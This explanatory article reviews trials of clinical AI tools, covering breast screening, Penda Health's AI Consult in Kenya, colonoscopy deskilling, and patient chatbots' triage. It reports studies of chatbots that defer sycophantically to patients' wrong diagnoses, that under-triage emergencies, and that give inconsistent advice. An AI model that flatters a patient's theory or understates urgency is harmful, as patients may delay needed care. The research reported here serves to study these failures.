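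Panels also overrule human readers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that radiologists in a Swiss programme had noticed an abnormality in 26.1% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but the programme investigated only about half of these women further. Even so, in Warren and colleagues' study, the pairs acted on 41% of the later cancers flagged by two human readers and 25% of those flagged by a human or the AI. The AI's extra flags may have been on harder cases, so the gap does not measure prejudice against AI.

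Extra arbitration also offset some of the time the AI saved. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% there and by 44% at the other centre, if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Many of the authors work for Google, which made the AI. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the study.

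Warren and colleagues suggest that developers could help panels recognise good flags by letting the AI use earlier mammograms, reducing the number of false marks and showing how confident the AI is in each one. They also suggest that programmes could send women with very high scores straight to recall, without arbitration.

In the MASAI trial, radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of AI risk unless the AI had made an obvious mistake, according to a review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière. This made recall the default for these women, whereas an arbitration panel ordinarily needs a reason to act on a flag. The rule may help to explain why MASAI found so many more cancers, but the trial can't show how much it contributed, because the rule applied to the whole AI group.

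## What happened when clinics adopted AI advice

In a screening programme, a second reader or a panel can review what the AI flags, but in most clinics one clinician sees the patient and has a few minutes to decide what to do with the AI's advice. Researchers tested a language model under these conditions at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine instead of a medical degree. Clinical officers treat everything from infants' fevers to high blood pressure, often with no specialist to ask.

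### How AI Consult works

Penda's first LLM tool, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with AI Consult, a version that runs automatically.

Each time the officer finishes a part of the electronic record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o everything she has entered so far, without the patient's name. If the model finds no problem, she sees only a green tick. If it finds a moderate concern, she sees a yellow bell, which she can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that she has to acknowledge before she can continue. Yellow and red alerts give a reason and suggest an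 action, but she decides whether to take it.

In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow alert that his heart rate was high, with an instruction to check his heart. Through her stethoscope she heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that without the alert she would have sent him home.

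AI Consult is mainly a critic, because it comments on what the officer has already written. But an alert about her notes can appear before she enters a diagnosis, so a second opinion on the notes may influence the diagnosis. The model's input also includes her conclusions, as a critic's must, so its advice may drift towards them in the way that Lopez and colleagues found.

Penda first tried running the model only when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. Penda therefore moved the advice earlier, and it preferred a fast model to a slower one that might reason better. It also had to make red alerts harder to trigger, because early versions interrupted officers over gaps in the patient's history that they could not realistically fill.

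### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the AI while treating one patient would still know it when treating the next. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

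The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which group a patient was in.

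| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The AI group had slightly more treatment failures, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08; p = 0.13). The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and a ratio below 1 favours the AI.

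News accounts of the trial report its results differently. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw treatment failure rates, 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both say the difference was not statistically significant.

### How adjustment can reverse a result

Suppose a trial takes place in two clinics. Clinic A treats sicker patients, and most of its officers happen to be in the AI group.

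| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in clinic A | 33 of 1,100 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Failures in clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 11 of 1,100 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) |

Patients do better with AI in each clinic, but the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjusting for clinic shows the benefit of AI because it compares patients within the same clinic.

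The mix of clinics in the Kenyan trial differed greatly between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw rates make the AI look worse than it was. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so this is only the most likely reason. A few officers with unusually many failures in the AI group could have had a similar effect, since the statistical model also allowed for differences between officers.

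The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate, but it's still compatible with no benefit. It corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The results are somewhat uncertain because 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group were lost to follow-up. That is about 1% of patients or less, but each group had only about 100 failures, so a few unrecorded ones would affect the comparison.

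Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Under the same assumptions, a trial would need nearly six times as many patients to detect the reduction that the adjusted ratio suggests. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. The paper gives a figure of more than 100,000 to detect modest differences in rare events such as death and hospitalisation.

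### Better records

The panel also graded 2,000 patient records. Those written with AI Consult had higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), for the treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and for completeness (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27).

These ratings are good evidence that the records improved but weaker evidence that care did, because the reviewers had not examined the patients. AI Consult prompts officers to write down more and lets them copy its suggestions into the record, so an officer could produce a more convincing record without examining the patient any better.

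Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the particular decisions they checked. Officers with AI Consult handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of the feverish patients assessed, compared with 46% for officers without it. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for those without it, and malnutrition in 38% of the young children assessed for it, compared with 36%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the groups of feverish patients and young children were too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

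Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

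### What officers did with red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A diagram in the paper shows what the officers did with each kind of advice.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
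| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

The table shows both kinds of reliance error. Officers rejected 206 pieces of good advice outright, which is under-reliance, and acted at least partly on 25 pieces of bad advice, which is over-reliance. Under-reliance was more common mainly because there was much more good advice than bad.

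Officers followed at least part of the advice in 78% of the good alerts and 60% of the bad ones, so they told good alerts from bad to some extent, but not well. The 60% figure is based on only 42 alerts.

The panel judged 716 of the officers' 1,000 responses to the advice (71.6%) unjustified. In 487 of these, the officer had followed part of the advice. An officer might, for example, record a missing temperature but leave an unnecessary antibiotic on the prescription. The panel accepted 180 of the 195 decisions to follow advice fully, 86 of the 573 decisions to follow it partly, and 18 of the 232 decisions to reject it. The panel seems to have expected officers to follow sound advice almost completely.

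Some of those officers may have had good reasons that the record didn't show. A patient might have refused a blood test or been unable to pay for it. So 71.6% is probably an upper estimate of how often officers responded badly.

AI Consult can also show a green tick when something is wrong. An officer who takes the tick as reassurance makes an omission error. Reviewing red alerts can't reveal these cases, so to measure the errors, reviewers would need to examine visits that produced no alert.

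### Fewer errors without better outcomes

An earlier study of the same tool had much more positive results. Korom and colleagues compared officers who had AI Consult with officers who did not, across 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with AI Consult. The reduction was largest for errors in taking the patient's history, at 32%.

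The published figures imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in roughly 35% of visits without AI and 29% with it, and a treatment error in roughly 55% and 48%, respectively. But when Penda telephoned patients afterwards, only 4.3% of those treated without AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of the errors that physicians found had no effect that patients noticed soon afterwards. Alastair Denniston, who co-authored the randomised trial, gives one reason in the University of Birmingham account. Many primary care patients have illnesses that pass without treatment, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. For example, a child with a viral infection will usually recover whether or not the officer prescribes a useless antibiotic.

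With AI Consult, officers made about 55 fewer diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. As a rough estimate, if one in 20 of these errors would have led to treatment failure, the AI would prevent about 3 failures per 1,000 patients. An effect that small is well within the range that the randomised trial could not rule out, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

If Njeri had sent the infant home, his cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and a researcher who telephoned would have heard that he was better. Some benefits arrive too late for a 14-day follow-up. Treating high blood pressure, for example, prevents strokes years later. Outcomes also depend on what happens outside the clinic, such as whether the family can afford the medicine.

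Less encouragingly, some of the reduction in errors may appear only in the records and not in the care itself. Korom and colleagues' physicians also worked from the records, so the same doubt applies to their ratings. GPT-4.1 rated the visits too and found 22% fewer treatment errors with AI, compared with the physicians' 13%. This may be because an OpenAI model tends to rate notes favorably when another OpenAI model has shaped them.

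The two studies also introduced the tool differently. In the 2025 study, the benefit grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use AI Consult, whereas the trial added no incentives to follow its advice. Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote the 2025 paper. They had reasons to want the tool to succeed, but also the means to make it work well.

### Certified software that saved time

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (September 2026) reported that a certified diagnostic system had made physicians faster but no more accurate. The finding comes from ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM product whose European CE mark allows its sale for medical use. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues describe the trial in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed (Yesil Science, *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy*, 2026).

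In ALLIANCE, 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway diagnosed three published cases of uncommon inflammatory diseases rather than patients in a clinic. Only about a quarter specialised in rheumatology, the field that treats these diseases. All the physicians first answered without help, then consulted either an AI called Prof. Valmed or conventional resources. The AI therefore gave a second opinion.

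| | With Prof. Valmed | With conventional resources |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct at first | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Physicians who looked things up in the usual way improved just as much as those who used the AI, so the rise from 22.2% to 33.3% does not show that the AI worked better than usual lookup. The 10-point difference in the third row favours Prof. Valmed but was not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

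The software and the physicians who used it each put the correct diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, so the physicians may often have adopted its answer. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, the reverse of the Kenyan pattern. The accuracy of the advice may explain much of this difference. The software's leading diagnosis was wrong in two-thirds of cases, so physicians had many chances to follow bad advice and few to reject good advice, whereas officers in Kenya mostly saw good advice.

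Physicians using Prof. Valmed also became more overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Yesil Science reports no significant difference in confidence between the groups, which suggests that any source of help can have this effect.

It is uncertain whether the time saved would carry over to a clinic. A physician working from a written case only has to search and think, and the AI shortens the search. In a real consultation, she also has to question and examine the patient, and AI Consult did not shorten consultations in Kenya. With only three cases, a different choice of diseases could have changed the accuracy result.

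### Detection without AI after AI arrives

These trials measured clinicians while the AI was available. Clinicians who use it every day may get worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Much of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI draws a box around anything suspicious on the screen. The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites.

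Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. They compared those from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after, when doctors used AI for some colonoscopies but not others. The counts are in The Hospitalist.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
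| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), according to HMP Global Learning Network.

The before-and-after design makes it hard to attribute the decline to AI, because other things changed too. Doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the clinics adopted AI, as Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, and may have given each one less attention. The last row of the table also fits a more general decline. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance.

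If the AI was responsible, the 19 doctors may have become less careful rather than less skilled, because they had got used to waiting for it to draw a box. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues write of "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". A lapse in attention would harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but it might be easier to reverse.

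A real effect would also complicate trials of colonoscopy AI. If doctors who use the AI on some patients become less careful with the rest, comparing the two groups will overstate how much the AI adds to ordinary practice.

### Why the Norwegian study found no loss

The 2026 Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* tested doctors with different levels of experience. According to Life.hu, it followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in how well they performed without AI. A registry entry on Syfrah, apparently for the same trial, lists three consecutive phases: without AI, with it, and without it again.

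A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), ran from 2021 to 2023 at a single centre that installed AI in half its colonoscopy rooms. Adenoma detection without AI improved at the centre over the three years.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 13, of mixed experience | Novices excluded |
| Design | Before and after AI arrived | Without AI, with AI, without AI | Rooms with and without AI |
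| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
| Detection without AI | Fell | No significant change | Rose |

Researchers designed the Norwegian trial to look for learning and deskilling, which gives it an advantage over the Polish study of existing records. But the trial did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so seasonal changes, different patients or ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden a loss of skill. At the Japanese centre, three years of other improvements might likewise have outweighed a loss. With only 13 doctors, a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a moderate decline.

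The studies also counted different growths. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and only some polyps are adenomas. The Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. This matters because AI mostly helps with small growths. In the randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the gain was concentrated in adenomas under 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

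Both results could therefore be right if doctors used to AI overlook more tiny adenomas but still find the larger ones. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, the harm to patients could be small. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

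A stronger study would randomly choose which centres get the AI first and track colonoscopies done without AI at every centre. A change in workload or patient mix would then probably affect both groups of centres.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish study concerns doctors who had a skill before they began using AI. If they become careless, they can recover by practising without it, much as airline pilots receive special training to keep up skills they rarely use when flying on autopilot. Trainees who always work with AI face a different risk, which Nguyen calls never-skilling. They may never learn to search unaided, so they would have no earlier skill to recover.

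Studies of experienced doctors can't measure the risk that beginners who train with AI will fail to develop skill. Researchers would have to train some beginners with AI and others without it, then test both groups unaided. A lower score in the group trained with AI would show that skill had failed to develop, even though no individual had got worse.

Clinicians could also learn from AI advice. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which an officer's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult. They had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI pointed them out. But the same model that gave the advice also measured the improvement, so they may partly have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Penda could test this by switching the tool off for a few weeks and asking physicians to assess the officers' care.

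AI Consult may be better suited to teaching than a colonoscopy AI, because the clinical officer has to write something before she gets any feedback. The colonoscopy AI draws a box around a possible polyp while the doctor is still looking, which may save her from searching. This is a plausible reason to give trainees AI as a second opinion, but the studies of the two tools differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

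People also disagree about how much a lost skill matters. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad told Rosenbluth that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision. Its performance can change as patients and equipment change, so someone has to monitor it.

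Ahmad's argument is strongest where the clinician is supposed to catch the AI's errors. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas herself can still reject a box the AI draws around a harmless fold, but she is less likely to find an adenoma the AI misses.

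## Patients who ask an AI before or after the doctor

A patient who asks a chatbot at home has much less to check the answer against than a doctor, who can go back to the scan or examine the patient again. Suppose the 72-year-old man with heart failure becomes short of breath on a Sunday evening and types his symptoms into his phone. Nobody has listened to his chest or measured his oxygen. He may leave out his sore calf because he doesn't know that it matters, and he has no training to judge the reply. He also has to decide whether to go to hospital that night, rather than work out what is wrong with him as a doctor would. If the chatbot reassures him and he stays at home, no doctor will be there to correct it.

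*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) cites surveys in which 17% of US adults used AI chatbots for health advice every month and 9.9% of Australians had sought medical information from ChatGPT in the previous six months. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) gives a much higher figure of around 40 million US adults a day, which it attributes to OpenAI. The US survey's 17% would be about 45 million adults over a whole month. Either use has grown quickly since that survey or OpenAI's figure includes people in other countries.

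### What people achieve with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

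The Oxford-led team randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The team also gave each model the full scenarios directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
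| Person names one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people without one, but the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot.

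The first three rows show where relevant conditions were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition about a quarter less often when people described the scenario in their own words than when the models had the full text. Of the people whose chatbot did mention one, about half or more left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so people had shortened the list but done little to separate good suggestions from bad ones.

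Part of the gap between the models and the people may also exist because the models listed more conditions, and an answer counted as correct if any condition on it was relevant. List length can't explain the result for the level of care, because everyone gave only one answer there. But the models chose the right level only 56.3% of the time on average, so even someone who copied their advice would often have chosen the wrong one.

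Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of these. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

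The experiment took place in 2024, and newer models would probably do better when given the full scenarios. Whether people using them would also do better is less clear, because even a more knowledgeable model can't use a symptom that nobody mentions. The participants also weren't ill. Real patients know their own symptoms better than a stranger's, but they may be frightened or in pain.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the people had, and had difficulty with different scenarios. Developers who test a chatbot only on simulated patients may therefore overestimate how well it will work.

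### Advice on how urgently to get help

For a patient at home, the most important part of a chatbot's answer is usually how soon to seek care. The chatbot can recommend care that is less urgent than the patient needs (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage).

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test completed within days of the launch, using 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions. The service was running on GPT-5-mini in its thinking mode. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it under-triaged the patient, recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of an emergency department. In 83 of 128 responses to problems that patients could have watched at home (64.8%), it over-triaged them. According to the paper, most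 of these 83 responses recommended a scheduled appointment, one level too high, and none recommended an emergency department, although Digital Health reports that these patients were told to seek immediate care.

The 51.6% comes from only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the service under-triaged in none of its 128 responses. Combining the two sets gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the service misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The results suggest that it recognises dramatic emergencies and fails on those still developing. In one asthma response, it identified an early sign of failing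 breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The format of the test also affects how often models under-triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single letter from A to D and allowed no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one version of each vignette to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, 17% of the models' responses to the four emergency vignettes under-triaged the patient. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the vignettes as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a letter.

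Every free-text error was advice to get help the same day, which counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale has no same-day category. The errors therefore don't necessarily mean that free conversation made the models more dangerous. Many free-text answers also told the patient to go straight to hospital if some further symptom was present, which a single-letter answer can't do. In a separate experiment with a differently worded asthma case, free text had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered in its own words.

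Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that it is safer than it seemed. In the published data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the same four emergency vignettes in the single version they used. Their work is a good reason to distrust any single headline rate, including a low one.

Two other tests report rates for several chatbots, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* on questions about breathing problems and *Large language models for late-life depression* on depression in older people.

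| Topic | Chatbot | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Late-life depression | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Late-life depression | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Late-life depression | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

These rates look much lower than 51.6%, partly because they are shares of all responses, including those about problems that need no care and so cannot be under-triaged. Among the high-risk breathing questions, under-triage was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 such responses per model, but all three models sometimes gave high-risk patients advice that was not urgent enough.

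### Patients who already have a diagnosis in mind

Patients often come to a chatbot with a theory about what is wrong. The man with heart failure might write that it is "just my heart again" and ask whether to take an extra water tablet. Zuo and colleagues simulated stubborn patients like him. They turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations in which GPT-4o mini played the patient. In one version, the patient gave a full and neutral account. In the other, the patient believed a plausible wrong answer, stressed whatever fitted it and played down the rest without omitting the contrary facts. After three rounds, the chatbot had to choose among the four exam answers.

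The table shows how often each model chose correctly. The last two columns also come from conversations with the stubborn patient. For one column, the researchers instructed the chatbot to consider all relevant medical aspects. For the other, the reasoning model o1-mini read the conversation and chose the answer.

| Chatbot | Neutral patient | Stubborn patient | "Consider everything" prompt | o1-mini decides |
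|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 29.6% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 39.8% | 65.8% |

Accuracy fell by between 7 and 39 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing. Between 47% and 81% of the wrong answers matched the patient's, compared with the third that Zuo and colleagues would expect by chance. This pattern fits sycophancy, although the true chance level is probably higher than a third because the researchers deliberately gave the patient the most tempting wrong answer.

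The two strongest models recovered about half of the loss when told to consider everything, but the others recovered only 11–28%. Two other prompts did worse. Warning the models that the patient might be biased helped four of them and hurt two. Telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered accuracy in four of the six, perhaps because symptoms and opinions are hard to tell apart once a patient has combined them into one story.

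Most of the chatbots did better when o1-mini made the decision, but much of that gain came from o1-mini being better at exam questions. With a neutral patient, the same arrangement reached 78–85%, so the stubborn patient still lowered its score by 5 to 15 points. When o1-mini held the whole conversation, the drop was only 2 points. The patient's theory had apparently shaped the weaker chatbots' conversations before o1-mini read them.

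These models are all old, and few real patients hold to a theory as firmly as the simulated ones. Bean and colleagues' results also show that simulated patients can be poor substitutes for real ones. The simulation is good evidence that a patient's theory can mislead a chatbot, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

### A chatbot that takes the history before a specialist visit

In the Oxford experiment, people had to decide what to tell the chatbot and how to interpret its answer. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that takes over both tasks. It asks the questions and sends a report to a specialist, who then sees the patient.

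The trial included 2,069 patients (or relatives acting for them) and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. Patients who used PreA spent about three and a half minutes answering questions. The specialist then received a report with the history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists read the report for about 15 seconds before the consultation, so they saw the AI's opinion first.

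| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Care coordination, rated by specialists (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Patients who used PreA alone did as well as those who had staff to help them. Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA. Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for matched colleagues outside it, but this comparison was not randomised. The large difference in care coordination is less impressive because the report for patients without PreA gave only their age and sex. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings.

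Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists had copied PreA's assessments. Copying should have made their notes different from notes on patients without PreA. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two kinds of note, and the researchers found no significant differences in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this "compelling evidence" that specialists did not adopt the AI's content directly.

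It is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence that PreA had no influence. If an AI usually suggests what the specialist would have written anyway, copying it is hard to detect. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes in 66.7% of cases, and in most of the rest the specialist had written nothing to compare. Across history, diagnosis and tests, the two openly disagreed in only 2.8–5.7% of cases. Unlike Cusacovich and colleagues' experiment, the trial had no silent background runs to compare these figures with. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, which makes it unlikely that they ignored those suggestions.

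The trial's main outcomes were time and ratings, so they can't show whether patients got better diagnoses. The patients were also already at the hospital, so they didn't face the riskiest decision, which is whether to go.

### Checking a diagnosis the doctor has given

A patient who asks a chatbot after seeing a doctor already has a diagnosis, and a doctor has usually examined them. The chatbot may catch a mistake or raise a false alarm, and the balance between the two depends heavily on how often doctors are wrong about the patients who check. If a chatbot disputes 80% of wrong diagnoses and 10% of right ones, and doctors are wrong about 10% of these patients, it will catch 80 mistakes and raise 90 false alarms for every 1,000 patients. If doctors are wrong about 20%, it will catch 160 mistakes and raise 80 false alarms.

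| Per 1,000 patients who check | Doctor wrong about 50 | Doctor wrong about 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 160 |
| False alarms | 95 | 80 |
| Share of disputes that are justified | 30% | 67% |

The figures are invented, but as with the sepsis alerts, a warning is more likely to be right where the problem is more common. An AI's disagreement with the doctor therefore deserves more attention from a patient who checks because a treatment isn't working than from one who checks every diagnosis. A false alarm does little harm if the patient rings the surgery with a question, but it could do a great deal if he stops taking his tablets.

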